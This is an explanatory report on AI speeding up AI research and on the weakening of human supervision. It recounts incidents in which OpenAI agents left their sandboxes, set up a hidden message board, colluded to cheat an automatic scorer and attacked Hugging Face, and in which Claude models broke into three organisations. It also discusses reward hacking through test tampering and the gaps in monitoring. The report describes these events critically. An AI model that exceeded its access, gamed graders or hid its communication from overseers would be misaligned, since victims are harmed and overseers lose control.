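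Growth in training compute would explain the faster progress only if that growth had itself sped up. Anthropic's training compute was already growing before October 2025, and on an index like this, multiplying compute by the same factor each year adds roughly the same number of points each year. If compute had been tripling every year and accounted for all the progress, Anthropic would have had to start multiplying it by nine every year to double the pace.

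METR had Anthropic's training compute figures for many areas of the company's work. Based on these, it says it is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. More experiments, better data, new ideas or additional staff could still have contributed.

### How much of the acceleration comes from AI

METR guesses that AI accounts for most of the current acceleration, perhaps about 80%. If the pace has doubled, then without AI's help Anthropic's models would be improving about 1.2 times as fast as before. METR thinks other causes probably played a large role in the acceleration in late 2025, and that AI's contribution has grown since.

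The evidence that AI caused the speedup is much weaker than the evidence that progress has sped up. METR ruled out faster growth in training compute, and the interviews and surveys it used are consistent with AI having doubled the pace, though the interviews might also be consistent with a smaller effect. To measure AI's contribution directly, Anthropic would have to have some teams work without AI for months, which no company in a race is likely to do. EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026) notes that METR cited no decisive evidence that AI was the cause.

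Anthropic's staff gave much higher numbers in informal Slack polls. Those who used the company's best internal model estimated, on average, that it made them about 12 times as productive. A few months earlier, staff had given half that figure for Claude Mythos 5. METR treated the polls as very weak evidence, because people put little effort into their answers and because individual gains don't add up to an equal gain for the whole company.

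The two figures could both be roughly right. By Amdahl's law, a researcher who becomes 12 times faster at just over half of her work, and no faster at the rest, is about twice as fast overall. The staff who were polled could also be badly wrong, as the developers in METR's 2025 trial were.

The acceleration came mostly from people working with AI. Anthropic's researchers told METR that they mainly use AI as an assistant. METR found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training by itself, though "signs of life" suggested that it might soon. Anthropic's finding that Claude leads 26% of its research is consistent with METR's, because a person still supervises those tasks and they may not be the most important ones.

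METR saw no evidence that a bottleneck in algorithms, data, or compute for training and experiments would stop further progress over the next 12 months. It has little confidence in this conclusion because its understanding of the possible bottlenecks changed several times during the assessment. thezvi writes that a naive extrapolation puts full recursive self-improvement less than a year away. METR's measurements don't establish that, because in the growth models discussed earlier, a self-improvement loop can double the pace of research and still slow down afterwards if the difficulty of finding new ideas rises fast enough.

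### Objections to the assessment

**Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most informative.** METR had submitted a report of about 100 pages, and Anthropic had the right to redact anything that wasn't public. METR could tell readers that something was missing and whether its conclusions depended on it, but it could not describe, among other things, key intermediate measures, estimates of algorithmic progress, and details of bottlenecks and forecasts. METR concedes that the public has to rely on its judgement far more than is ideal.

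Anthropic's co-founder Sam McCandlish accepted this criticism but defended the decision. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), he wrote that the details were commercially sensitive and could help other companies go faster. If METR is right about the risks of acceleration, that second concern is a good reason not to publish the details, but it doesn't justify keeping the evidence from a government or a second evaluator bound to secrecy. thezvi suggests that Congress subpoena the evidence.

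METR says that much of the redacted evidence has several plausible interpretations, and that researchers at both organisations are unsure how to fit it together. A second team could therefore reach a different conclusion from the same documents. The public has to take the overall judgement of about 2 on the experts' word, but can see at least part of the method used to measure the 1.9 figure.

**The index mostly covers tasks whose results are easy to check.** AI may be improving much more slowly at choosing research directions, which the agents in Kirgis and colleagues' experiment did badly. METR acknowledges this and limits its conclusion to well-specified tasks. Anthropic's tests are also becoming saturated, meaning the best models get nearly everything right and the tests no longer distinguish well between them.

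But the index can also understate progress. METR saw evidence that AECI scores have sometimes grown more slowly than the models' effects in the real world. And well-specified tasks are a large part of building an AI model, so faster progress on them matters even if research taste doesn't improve. The bigger problem is that supervising research isn't a well-specified task, so a model could gain two years' worth of points on the index without getting better at recognising that an experiment was a bad idea.

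**Anthropic's earlier progress may have been unusually slow.** That would make the later acceleration look larger than it was. In the example above, 19 points a year is 1.9 times the old rate of 10, but if a normal rate was 13 or 14, it would be only about 1.4 times the normal rate.

METR gets the same figure when it includes models from all developers. It offers two explanations for the difference. Anthropic's earlier figures may be too low, in which case 1.9 exaggerates the change. Or Anthropic may have tuned its models to benchmarks less than its competitors did, in which case its own history is probably the better guide. The comparison is also uneven because the unreleased models METR had access to in this assessment were Anthropic's. The true acceleration is probably somewhat below 1.9, but even 1.4 would be a large change in the pace of a whole company's work.

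**Anthropic was spending more.** A company that hires people and buys chips should make faster progress even if its AI contributes nothing. METR's analysis covers the compute used for training, but a company also needs chips for experiments and for running its agents. Cunningham and colleagues found that research effort at AI companies had already been roughly tripling every year, so growth in effort could explain an acceleration only if that growth had itself sped up.

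Some of the effect of the new spending should also be credited to AI. If Anthropic pays for thousands of agents that speed up its research, AI caused the acceleration, even though it required money. The company may have to keep buying more chips to maintain that acceleration, so METR's result is better evidence that AI speeds up research than that research has become self-sustaining.

Anthropic planned to sell shares to the public in November, in what could be the largest initial public offering ever, according to KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says*. A report that its models are improving twice as fast might attract investors, and Anthropic chose what METR could see and publish.

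But the finding was also awkward for Anthropic, because Dario Amodei had called on the industry in September to improve its models more slowly, and METR found that his own company had sped up. Anthropic had not been advertising a doubling, and METR thought the company's public report in August had understated the acceleration, whereas a company inflating its figures for investors would be expected to overstate it.

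METR has its own conflicts of interest. It is funded by donations, but it depends on companies for access, and it notes that it could lose future access if it criticises redactions. One member of the team had also discussed a job at Anthropic, received an offer and turned it down. A colleague without that conflict reviewed the member's work.

The assessment also doesn't cover how Anthropic divides its compute between improving capabilities and working on safety, which has more to do with supervision. METR had planned to check this, but Anthropic dropped the check midway. The public therefore knows roughly how much faster Anthropic's models are improving, but has no outside assessment of whether its safety work is keeping up.

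### The dispute over Anthropic's own reports

METR had criticised Anthropic's evidence before. In February 2026 the company published a risk report arguing that Claude Opus 4.6 and weaker models were very unlikely to cause a catastrophe by automating research. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and found that the evidence did not adequately support it.

One problem was a survey of how Anthropic's staff used the model. METR objected to its small sample, wording and coarse answer options, and noted that earlier METR research had shown how hard it is to get well-calibrated answers to such questions. Anthropic had also counted a missing answer as a "no". More fundamentally, Anthropic overlooked the possibility that AI could dramatically speed up research long before fully automating it. METR later estimated that this was already happening at Anthropic by October.

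METR still agreed that the risk from Opus 4.6 was very low, but for other reasons. Its own tests suggested that the model could not do the research, and nobody had publicly reported the model automating any important field. METR would probably have disagreed with the conclusion if it had relied only on Anthropic's report. In an updated review, METR noted that Anthropic's report relied substantially on evidence the public could not see, such as internal tests of research ability and monitoring for signs of acceleration.

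In the public version of its next risk report, in August, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes a less definite private version. Anthropic's central estimate there was just below 2. The company thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but considered it plausible that the true figure exceeded 2. METR calculated from the private figures that one of Anthropic's main indicators implied an acceleration by a factor of 1.97.

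METR reviewed the August report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), published on the same day as its own assessment. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that they had already crossed an early warning threshold in the company's safety policy. Ajeya Cotra, who works at METR, wrote that in her reading they had crossed it.

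In September, between the two METR publications and the August report, Anthropic again found no sustained doubling. thezvi recalls that the system card for Claude Opus 5.5 gave an acceleration of at least 1.5. The published estimates differ less than the dispute suggests.

| Estimate of the acceleration | Where it comes from |
|---|---|
| Less than 2 | Anthropic's public risk report, August |
| 1.97 | METR's calculation from one indicator in the private version |
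| At least 1.5 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5, September |
| 1.7 | Anthropic's system card for Claude Haiku 5.5 |
| 1.9 | METR's measurement with unreleased models, November |
| About 2 | METR's overall judgement, November |

METR's measurement of 1.9 is below 2, so Anthropic's August statement could be literally true. The disagreement is mostly about what readers would infer from it. Someone who reads "not yet by a factor of 2" might imagine 1.3, and METR thought "roughly 2" would have been more informative. A company can also pass 2 for a month or two and still say it has seen no "sustained" doubling.

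The difference matters because the safety measures tied to a threshold may take longer to build than the figure takes to reach it. A company that sets its own threshold also has a reason to say only that its figure is below the threshold, even when it is just below. Until METR saw the private report, outsiders could not have distinguished a company at 1.3 from one at 1.97.

McCandlish wrote that many of METR's conclusions matched his own, but that it was hard to say exactly how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. He promised that the company would publish its own analysis in the following weeks, including where it stood relative to its safety policy.

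### Other companies

METR has also looked inside other AI companies to study a different question, the risk that agents used there might pursue aims of their own. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI took part in this pilot exercise in February and March 2026. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* says that the companies gave it access to their most capable internal models and that, apart from the exceptions it names, they removed nothing important to its conclusions. Companies can evidently let outsiders publish much of what they find about misbehaving agents, but the causes of faster progress are a more sensitive trade secret.

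In October 2026, METR's list of company assessments included tests of several OpenAI models and the investigation of the Hugging Face attack, but no study of how fast research was accelerating at OpenAI, Google or Meta. OpenAI's claim to have built a research intern therefore still depends on its own measurements, and METR's figure of about 2 applies only to Anthropic.

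## What happens when people supervise AI at scale

Anthropic and OpenAI publish figures on how much work their agents do, but Bodkin and colleagues point out that none of these figures measures whether staff understand that work. The best evidence on supervision at scale therefore comes from studies that count who reviews AI-written code at a software company and in open-source projects, and from several AI companies' accounts of how long they took to notice that their agents had broken into other organisations' systems.

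### Twice the code, fewer human reviews

In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a mid-sized software company told its engineers to use AI to double their output within a year, measured in pull requests, which are proposed code changes that colleagues can review before merging. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 of the company's developers and 196,212 of their pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

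The company reached its target after ten months. The average active developer proposed 21.2 changes a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, or 2.09 times as many. By then the company labelled about 90% of its changes as written by AI. The median change also grew from 35 lines to 61, so the developers had not simply cut their work into smaller pieces.

AI probably didn't cause all of this growth. He and colleagues compared developers who had started using AI against coworkers observed in the same months, and their main estimate was a gain of 1.46 times. Developers chose when to start, so even that figure may partly reflect how keen they were. The company also didn't limit spending on AI tools, and most firms would probably gain less.

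The company had more developers and more changes per developer, so the total number of changes rose to 3.1 times its early 2025 level. The number of people reviewing them rose to only 1.5 times its earlier level, so each reviewer had about twice as many changes to handle. The company dealt with this mostly by handing reviews to AI.

| Share of all changes | Early in the study | Late in the study |
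|---|---|---|
| At least one person reviewed it | 89% | 68% |
| A person wrote a comment on it | About 39% | About 21% |
| A person approved it without comment | About 50% | About 50% |
| An AI tool reviewed it | About 19% | About 84% |

Because the total number of changes tripled, these percentages don't show how much each group grew. People commented on about 1.7 times as many changes as before, so the company had not given up careful review. But the number of changes that no person reviewed grew about ninefold, as their share rose from 11% to 32%.

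The typical reviewer kept commenting on about three changes a month, while the number she approved without comment roughly doubled. Some of those approvals may have followed a careful reading, since a change with nothing wrong needs no comment. Reviewers also took about 20% longer to go from first review to merge when AI had written the change, even after He and colleagues controlled for the change's author, month and size. This suggests that at least some of the people who still reviewed AI's work were checking it before they approved it.

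### What a flat error rate can show

The shift away from human review did not produce an obvious rise in errors. Developers undid ("reverted") about the same share of changes as before. The share they merged fell from 91% to 85%, which He and colleagues describe as essentially flat. In the two weeks after an AI-written change was merged, its author was no more likely to open a bug fix than a new feature in the same part of the company's code. He and colleagues read these results as evidence against a sudden drop in quality.

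The merge rate is a poor measure of review quality because a careless reviewer merges bad changes along with good ones. The revert rate is more useful, but developers revert only the changes whose faults they notice. Suppose 2 in 100 changes have a serious fault and developers notice half of those faults. They revert 1% of changes, and one fault per 100 changes stays in the code. If review gets worse, 4 in 100 changes might have a serious fault, and developers might notice only a quarter of them. They would still revert 1% of changes, but three faults per 100 changes would stay in the code.

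The rate may also have stayed flat because the human reviews that disappeared were catching few faults, or because the AI reviewers caught as many as people would have. The company's data don't show which is true. Even if the share of faulty changes stayed the same, tripling the number of changes would triple the number of faulty ones.

A flat revert rate is less reassuring for an AI company than for an ordinary software firm, because it is better evidence about ordinary bugs than about misalignment. Customers complain when a bug breaks a product, and somebody reverts the change. But if an agent weakens a safety test, nothing crashes and the next model appears to do better, so nobody has a reason to investigate.

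### Which changes people skip

Studies of open-source software seem to disagree about how closely people review code written with AI. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that changes by four of the five agents studied received more comments on average than changes by people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which people went through 11.8% more rounds of review when AI had written the code. But *On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most changes people made with AI received no explicit review before projects closed them. Contributors who owned little of the code got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than a project's core members did.

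An agent's changes can get more comments on average even when reviewers ignore more of them, because a few changes can attract most of the comments. Suppose an agent proposes ten changes, and reviewers ignore six and write five comments on each of the other four. The average is two comments per change. If a person proposes ten changes and gets one comment on each, the average is only one, although reviewers looked at all ten of her changes and only four of the agent's.

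Projects also seem to decide which changes to review by how risky they look. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) examined projects that merge some changes without review. For changes made by agents, these projects skipped review of 69% of changes to tests and 41% of refactoring (reorganising code without changing what it does), but only 25% of bug fixes. For changes made by people, the rates ranged from 8% to 14%.

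Tests are the part of an agent's work that people check least. This is a reasonable way to save time if the worry is that the product will break, because customers never run the tests. But it makes reward hacking harder to catch, because an agent can change the test instead of the code.

Open-source AI projects are the projects most like an AI company's own work. Bodkin and colleagues analysed the leading ones and found that people wrote fewer review comments per line of code as output rose, and far fewer on code from accounts that run fleets of agents.

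A few people inside the companies have also given first-hand reports. Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, has described the steps by which organisations adopt AI, and placed Anthropic on step 3, "pushing toward 4". At step 3, as Bodkin and colleagues summarise it, people manage by exception only. At step 4, Claude starts most of the agents, and hundreds or thousands run at once. Another Anthropic employee described "days where everything breaks and I don't understand why". One person's account is weak evidence about a whole company, but a loss of understanding would feel like this to the people working there.

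### Why people supervise agents badly

Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that the way companies now build agents makes careful supervision nearly impossible, and that working with agents for a long time makes people worse at supervising them.

The first half of their argument is about design. Someone using an agent is trying to get her own work done and is also supposed to judge whether each of the agent's steps is safe. The agent keeps asking for permission, and after enough requests she stops paying close attention to what she approves. To judge even one step properly, she needs to know the agent's plan, what it has already done and which tools it is using. That information is extensive and scattered, and it arrives faster than she can read it. She can rely on the agent's own summary, but experiments have shown that agents sometimes conceal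 failures and that their written reasoning doesn't always reflect what drove their actions.

People cope with supervising AI at scale by taking shortcuts. Mitchell and colleagues cite a 2026 study of experienced developers who supervised coding agents. The developers tended to treat an agent's plan as a faithful guide to what it would do, and assumed that code was correct if it passed its tests. These shortcuts usually save time and do little harm. They fail when an agent departs from its plan or tampers with a test, which is when supervision matters most.

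The second half of the argument is close to Lin and colleagues' point that people who rarely see failures get little practice at handling them. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge called this an "irony of automation" in 1983.

Mitchell et al. and Bodkin et al. cite several studies in which people's skills suffered when they used AI, but some of these studies are much stronger than others.

Shen and Tamkin (2026) provide the clearest evidence of cause and effect. In their experiments, developers who used AI to work with an unfamiliar programming library understood less and were worse at reading code and finding bugs than those who worked without it. On average, they were not significantly faster either. The developers were randomly assigned to use AI or not, so AI very likely caused the difference in skills. But they were learning something new, so the experiments show that AI can stop people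 from acquiring a skill, not that experts lose skills they already have.

A 2025 study of colonoscopy is closer to the situation of an expert supervisor. It examined doctors at several medical centres and suggests that they may lose skill after working with AI that helps them spot abnormalities. The study was observational, so other changes at the time could have contributed to any decline.

The evidence from essay writing is the least relevant. People who wrote with a language model remembered less of their essays, felt less ownership of them, and showed weaker brain connectivity while writing. Nobody has shown that this weaker connectivity makes a person worse at catching an agent's mistakes.

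Mitchell and colleagues argue that "oversight degrades the overseer", but the three studies support the narrower claim that people who let AI do a task get worse at it. None of the studies had people supervise agents for months and then measured how many faults those people caught. The narrower claim is still bad news for AI companies, because a researcher who no longer writes training code will probably get worse at judging it.

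The decline is probably not inevitable. Bodkin and colleagues cite a 1996 experiment in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and were less inclined to accept a suggestion just because it came from a machine. Engineers might be more careful if their company expects them to explain their agents' work, even when the explanations reveal no problems.

Mitchell and colleagues also describe a potential feedback loop in which bad supervision makes itself worse. Developers often use people's approval as a training signal. If a tired supervisor approves plans that sound fluent and confident, training rewards such plans, and the next model writes plans that are even easier to approve without thinking. So far this is a hypothesis, but it could happen without anyone intending it.

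One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned to judge search results. Mitchell and colleagues reply that a search engine returns a document for people to evaluate, whereas they have to authorise an agent's actions as they happen, and that agents are changing faster than people can learn their weaknesses. This reply is more convincing for individuals than for organisations. The software company that He and colleagues describe did adapt, but it did so by rebuilding its review process around AI and having people review a smaller share of the work.

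Another objection is that better tools will solve the problem. Mitchell and colleagues partly agree, and many of their proposals are tools, such as one that lets a reviewer record her own judgement before seeing the agent's recommendation. Other proposals are for managers, who could rotate staff, have them regularly do the work without AI, and make sure the person who approves a result doesn't benefit from its approval.

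Mitchell and colleagues' most useful proposal may be to plant known errors in agents' work and count how many the supervisor catches. Airports similarly insert fake images of weapons into the X-ray scans that security staff check. A company could use this test to find out whether its revert rate is flat because the code is good or because supervisors are missing faults. But it would have to watch its employees closely, and Mitchell and colleagues warn that managers could use the results to judge staff performance.

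### How long it took to notice the incidents of 2026

For real incidents, Chan and colleagues propose that companies look back and record the "time to discovery" of each flaw, sorted by severity. Discovering a problem with agents requires both noticing that something odd is happening and grasping how serious it is. In 2026, OpenAI was much faster at noticing that something was odd than at grasping how serious it was.

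In May, OpenAI was training several research models that it did not plan to release. The agents worked in sandboxes, which are computing environments meant to keep a model away from other systems, and many were not allowed to use the internet or contact each other. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) dates the first sign of trouble to May 12, when an agent left a note for other agents in a shared internal service. Agents gradually turned this service into a message board, and on May 26 one of them also reached the internet.

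An internal team saw some of this activity in late May. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that a security tool raised an alert on June 27. Responders traced it to agents using the message board, but the staff on call decided they didn't need to stop the test. On July 4, the agents' activity crashed the shared service. The security team fixed the weaknesses it knew about and rebuilt the service, which unintentionally erased the message board. According to OpenAI, the leaders who handled the crash did not know about the board or what the communication between agents meant. Agents had a new board running by July 8.

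The agents were taking a cybersecurity test of 898 tasks, including 198 that no OpenAI model had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that the agents discussed on the board. Ryan Greenblatt (2026) of Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, joined METR in an outside investigation, which found that the agents had worked out a general way to cheat within four hours, then spent days trying to make the automatic scorer accept it. Roughly 1,200 agents used the board between July 7 and July 13. The cheating grew into an attack on Hugging Face, which about 700 of them joined. By July 11, they were running their own code on the company's servers.

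Hugging Face disclosed the attack on July 16. OpenAI contacted the company the next day, but only as a customer asking whether the attack had affected its data, according to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*. On July 19, another alert led OpenAI's security team to agents that had broken into OpenAI's own systems. The team found Hugging Face credentials among the agents' files on July 20 and contacted Hugging Face again. In *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, the software developer Simon Willison (2026) highlights that OpenAI discovered the attackers were its own agents when it asked for the credentials to be revoked and learned that they already had been.

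OpenAI's disclosure on July 21 prompted Anthropic to check the logs of its own security tests, according to SiliconANGLE's *Anthropic discloses that Claude hacked three organizations during internal tests* (2026). Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) says that Claude models had reached the internet during tests and gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations. The incidents went back to April, and two of the three organisations had not noticed them, according to State of AI's *Anthropic Says Claude Models Breached Three Organizations During Cybersecurity Tests* (2026).

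| What happened | Began | Who noticed first | Time to notice | Time until the company grasped how serious it was |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI agents communicated on an unauthorised message board | May 12 | An OpenAI team | About 2 weeks | About 10 weeks |
| OpenAI agents attacked the company's own systems | July 9 | An automatic alert at OpenAI | 10 days | 11 days |
| OpenAI agents ran code on Hugging Face's servers | July 11 | Hugging Face | 5 days at most | 9 days |
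| Claude models broke into three organisations | April | Anthropic, in a search of old logs | About 3 months | About 3 months |

The OpenAI rows overlap because they involve many of the same agents and the company understood all of it at about the same time, on July 20. When a company "grasped" something is also a matter of judgement, but no reasonable choice of dates would make the delays short compared with the four hours the agents took to learn to cheat.

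The message board shows that supervision by exception can fail even when the monitor works. The tool flagged the right activity on June 27, two weeks before agents were running code at Hugging Face, but the people who looked at it let the test continue. Their decision may have seemed reasonable at the time. The team that saw the agents' behaviour in May, the staff on call in June and the leaders who handled the crash in July each knew only part of what had happened. OpenAI later found that the team's observations had not reached the leaders.

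OpenAI also missed a trend in training. When it reviewed old records, it found that agents had increasingly probed and exploited their surroundings during a training run that contributed to the research model behind most of the attack. Some agents had earned rewards this way, which strengthened the behaviour. One agent, whose task was to recreate a program without seeing it, broke into the place where the original was stored, copied it and got a high score.

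Even afterwards, people could not read everything the agents had written. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) describe spending six days at OpenAI in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. According to SC Media UK's *1,200 OpenAI agents colluded to cheat evaluations*, they used about $400,000 worth of access to AI models. They acknowledged that the agents they relied on had much worse judgement than human researchers. OpenAI chose the period the investigation covered.

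### How much these incidents prove

None of these agents was building its own successor. Most of the incidents happened in cybersecurity tests, where the companies had asked the models to break into systems, and the rest happened in training runs. OpenAI had also switched off protections that are in place for its customers. In a test it designed after the attack, its models were more than 100 times less likely to compromise outside infrastructure when they had the standard ChatGPT instructions and controls. The incidents are therefore very weak evidence of how often an ordinary coding agent would do anything similar.

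Like the tests, automated research would involve large numbers of agents that work for days, use the same internal services and get, on average, only seconds of human attention per hour of work. The people running the tests believed that the sandboxes kept the agents contained, even though they had more reason than most to be suspicious, because they were testing how well the agents could attack computer systems. Someone supervising agents that tidy up training code would expect much less trouble.

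Axios reports that the 956 stored secrets the agents could read at OpenAI included credentials for the sensors of the company's security monitoring tool, which was meant for monitoring them. OpenAI found little evidence that the agents had tried to deceive human reviewers, as opposed to automatic graders. A model trying to avoid supervision might have made better use of those credentials.

Such incidents seem to be rare, which is the strongest reason not to read too much into all this. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic found its three incidents after reviewing more than 141,000 test runs, or about one in 47,000. That rate is low, but a company that runs tens of thousands of agents gets through 47,000 runs quickly. Anthropic was also looking for one kind of misbehaviour, and other kinds may have been more common.

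About 500 of the 1,200 agents on OpenAI's message board did not join the attack. Some wrote that it was clearly unethical and left, and a few tried to stop others from copying private data. One agent that did take part noted in its reasoning that the attack was "arguably unauthorized". A supervisor who had read any of this in time would have known that something was badly wrong.

OpenAI already had automatic monitoring of the reasoning of most of its internal coding agents, but it was not running on these tests. The company says its current monitoring system would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents broke into Hugging Face. This is plausible, but OpenAI improved the system after the break-in, and a monitor should do well on an incident that its developers have just studied. Pachocki has also warned that OpenAI can rely less and less on this kind of monitoring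 as its models change. In June, the staff on call received an alert but let the test continue. OpenAI therefore now expects them to pause the work in the most severe cases unless they can show within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

The companies eventually found, disclosed and acted on these incidents. OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release and kept its largest planned training run on hold, at what it calls significant cost. This is evidence that people there could still stop the work. But both companies needed outside help to find out what their agents had done. OpenAI connected the attack to its agents only after Hugging Face had disclosed it, and Anthropic searched its logs only after OpenAI's announcement. If Hugging Face had kept quiet, Claude's intrusions might have stayed undiscovered for longer than three months.

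Stopping the agents took time as well. By July 23, OpenAI's staff had reported that all work with the family of models behind the attack was shut down. On July 29, they found another version of the model still available and shut it down too.

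## What researchers and critics say is being sold

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking a test, and nobody has yet observed agents running most of a company's research. Judging whether that would end well therefore depends partly on expert opinion. Experts' explanations of what they expect to go wrong, and why, are more informative than a count of their opinions, which depends on who agreed to be interviewed and what they were asked.

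### The survey of 25 researchers

In *AI Researchers' Perspectives on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (Field, Douglas and Krueger, 2026), 20 of the 25 leading researchers interviewed identified automated AI research as one of the most severe and urgent risks from AI. Each interview lasted 40 to 60 minutes and took place in August or September 2025. Seven of the researchers worked at frontier AI companies, four had left such companies, nine were academics, and five worked elsewhere in industry or at nonprofits.

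The interviewers asked open questions, such as how worried people were about automated research compared with other AI risks. They did not ask people to rate the risk as severe or urgent. For the paper's charts, Claude read the anonymised transcripts one at a time and sorted each person's position into a category. The first author worked out the paper's other categories alone, without a second reader to check them.

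The sample was not random either. Field and colleagues invited 182 people, and 157 didn't take part. They found seven participants by searching for papers on topics such as recursive self-improvement, eight through conference workshops, and ten through recommendations and personal contacts. Some of those ten came from a training programme for AI safety researchers that also funded the study. People found in these ways have probably thought about the subject more than most AI researchers, and may worry about it more. Depending on how many of the 157 shared the majority's view, between 11% and 97% of those invited held it.

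Field and colleagues found that only two participants clearly dismissed recursive self-improvement (RSI), and 16 of the 25 transcripts contained some scepticism about explosive growth. Semafor's *Research and development of new AI could soon be undertaken by AI* (2026) reported this more strongly, saying that 20 experts "rated" the risk severe and urgent and that all but two said automated research could lead to an intelligence explosion.

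In the interviews, researchers at frontier companies mostly saw a clear path to automated research, while academics more often expected major obstacles, such as AI's difficulty in telling a great idea from a mediocre one. Sceptics pointed out that the companies depend on investors and have a reason to exaggerate. A company researcher replied that academics fear losing funding if they even discuss the subject. Both may be right, so a count of opinions wouldn't settle the matter, and the interviews are more useful for the reasons people gave.

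According to the paper's summary, 17 of the 25 participants thought that companies or governments would increasingly keep their best research models to themselves. The detailed results show less agreement. Of the 20 participants who gave a clear answer about companies, ten expected them to keep such models internal, four expected public release, and six thought it would depend. Almost all participants favoured measures to make this work more transparent.

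### The joint paper of September 2026

*What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has 22 authors who don't usually sign the same document. They include Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, two senior computer scientists who have long warned about advanced AI, as well as Jakub Pachocki of OpenAI, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark and Eric Horvitz of Microsoft. InfoCom reports that the last three signed in a personal capacity, not on behalf of their employers.

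The paper is mainly about a software-driven intelligence explosion, in which AI improves data, algorithms and code so quickly that years of progress take months, even without better chips. The explosion is more likely to start with software because a company can use an improved model for research almost immediately, while new chips and factories take years to build.

One thing that could prevent this is diminishing returns, which the paper measures with a number called r, the returns to research effort. If r is above 1, fully automated research speeds up, which is the same condition as λ being larger than β in the growth model described earlier. Estimates from three areas of AI research put r between 1.2 and 1.9. If r stayed in that range and nothing else slowed research, the pace of progress would increase tenfold within about a year and a half, and progress that now takes a year would take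 five weeks.

The limited data suggest that software alone could not cause an intelligence explosion if experiments have to grow in proportion to the largest training runs, but nobody knows whether they do. The researchers have no data on which research tasks will stay hard to automate, and no direct evidence on how much training runs of three months or more would slow progress. They call the evidence preliminary and say that AI's contribution to productivity has not yet reached the level an explosion would need.

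They are less tentative about supervision, and they share the worry that people who do less of the research will become worse at catching its faults. Dawn Song, a co-author, told the Wall Street Journal that people can no longer monitor agents without the help of AI, according to 정 (2026), in *AI가 AI 개발하는 시대⋯석학들 "지능 폭발, 인류 위협*.

The list of names shows that some insiders also fear losing supervision. But the 22 signatories are not independent sources, because much of the paper's evidence on how far automation has gone comes from Anthropic and OpenAI. Clark also co-wrote one of the Anthropic posts it cites. If readers doubt the companies' figures, the fact that Hinton has repeated them is no added reason to believe them.

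Forecasts have the same weakness. In *Automating AI Research* (2026), Clark gave at least a 60% chance that AI research will happen without any human involvement by the end of 2028, and said he held this view reluctantly. In the Harvard Gazette's *Who knew self-improvement could be so terrifying?* (2026), the Harvard law professor Jonathan Zittrain said that anyone with a firm timetable struck him as "deluded or selling something". Clark gave a probability rather than a firm timetable. Zittrain also thinks the possibility deserves attention, because some of the boldest guesses about AI from 10 or 15 years ago have come true.

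Critics disagree about what, if anything, the companies are selling. Some say that the companies plan to supervise their AI less. Others say that automated research is worth paying for because humans don't have to check it, or that talk of self-improvement is mostly advertising. People often treat these complaints as one, but each needs its own evidence.

### Whether less supervision is the plan

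After the attack on Hugging Face, one might expect AI companies to supervise their next models more closely. The journalist Kelsey Piper (2026), in *Losing control of AI is actually the plan*, argues that they intend to do the reverse. Her argument has four premises:

1. The companies intend AI to do most of the work of building AI.
2. There will be far more agents than people can watch.
3. People will learn what the agents did mainly from reports that the agents write.
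4. Each new model will speed up work on the next, so people will have less time for each report.

Human supervision must therefore shrink, she concludes, and the companies are choosing this because they are going ahead anyway.

The best support for the first premise comes from the companies themselves. OpenAI aims to have an automated researcher by March 2028, and Anthropic writes that it is delegating a growing share of AI development to AI. Piper also cites an OpenAI report that the share of its research computing power going to internal coding agents rose a hundredfold in six months. That share must have started at 1% or less, since it can't exceed 100%. The increase is good evidence of rapid growth, but it doesn't show that agents now use most of the computing power.

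The companies' figures also support the second premise. Anthropic runs about 30,000 agents at a time. OpenAI's research organisation uses 5.7 workdays of agent effort for each human workday, according to *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), a report from Apollo Research, which tests AI models for misalignment. Dean Ball, an AI policy writer who now works at OpenAI, thinks much of the alarm about RSI is misplaced, but in February he expected each leading lab's effective workforce to grow from thousands to hundreds of thousands within a year or two, most of it AI (*On Recursive Self-Improvement (Part I)*, Foundation for American Innovation, 2026).

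Pistillo and colleagues estimate from Anthropic's figures that its human safety reviewers read about 50 agent transcripts a week out of the 50 to 100 million produced, or at most one in a million. Engineers also read the work of agents they direct, so people read more than this in total. But a single incident could easily overwhelm the safety reviewers. If it produced 5,000 flags and they kept reading 50 a week, they would need almost two years to read them all. They could presumably work faster in an emergency, but probably not the hundred times faster needed to finish in a week.

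The third premise is partly a forecast. Pachocki has written that results become harder to interpret as systems become more capable, and OpenAI has warned that careless RSI could leave people "unable to provide oversight on research processes they no longer understand". Neither statement means that people will know only what agents tell them. At Anthropic, AI already filters and summarises the flagged transcripts before a person sees them, which is a milder case.

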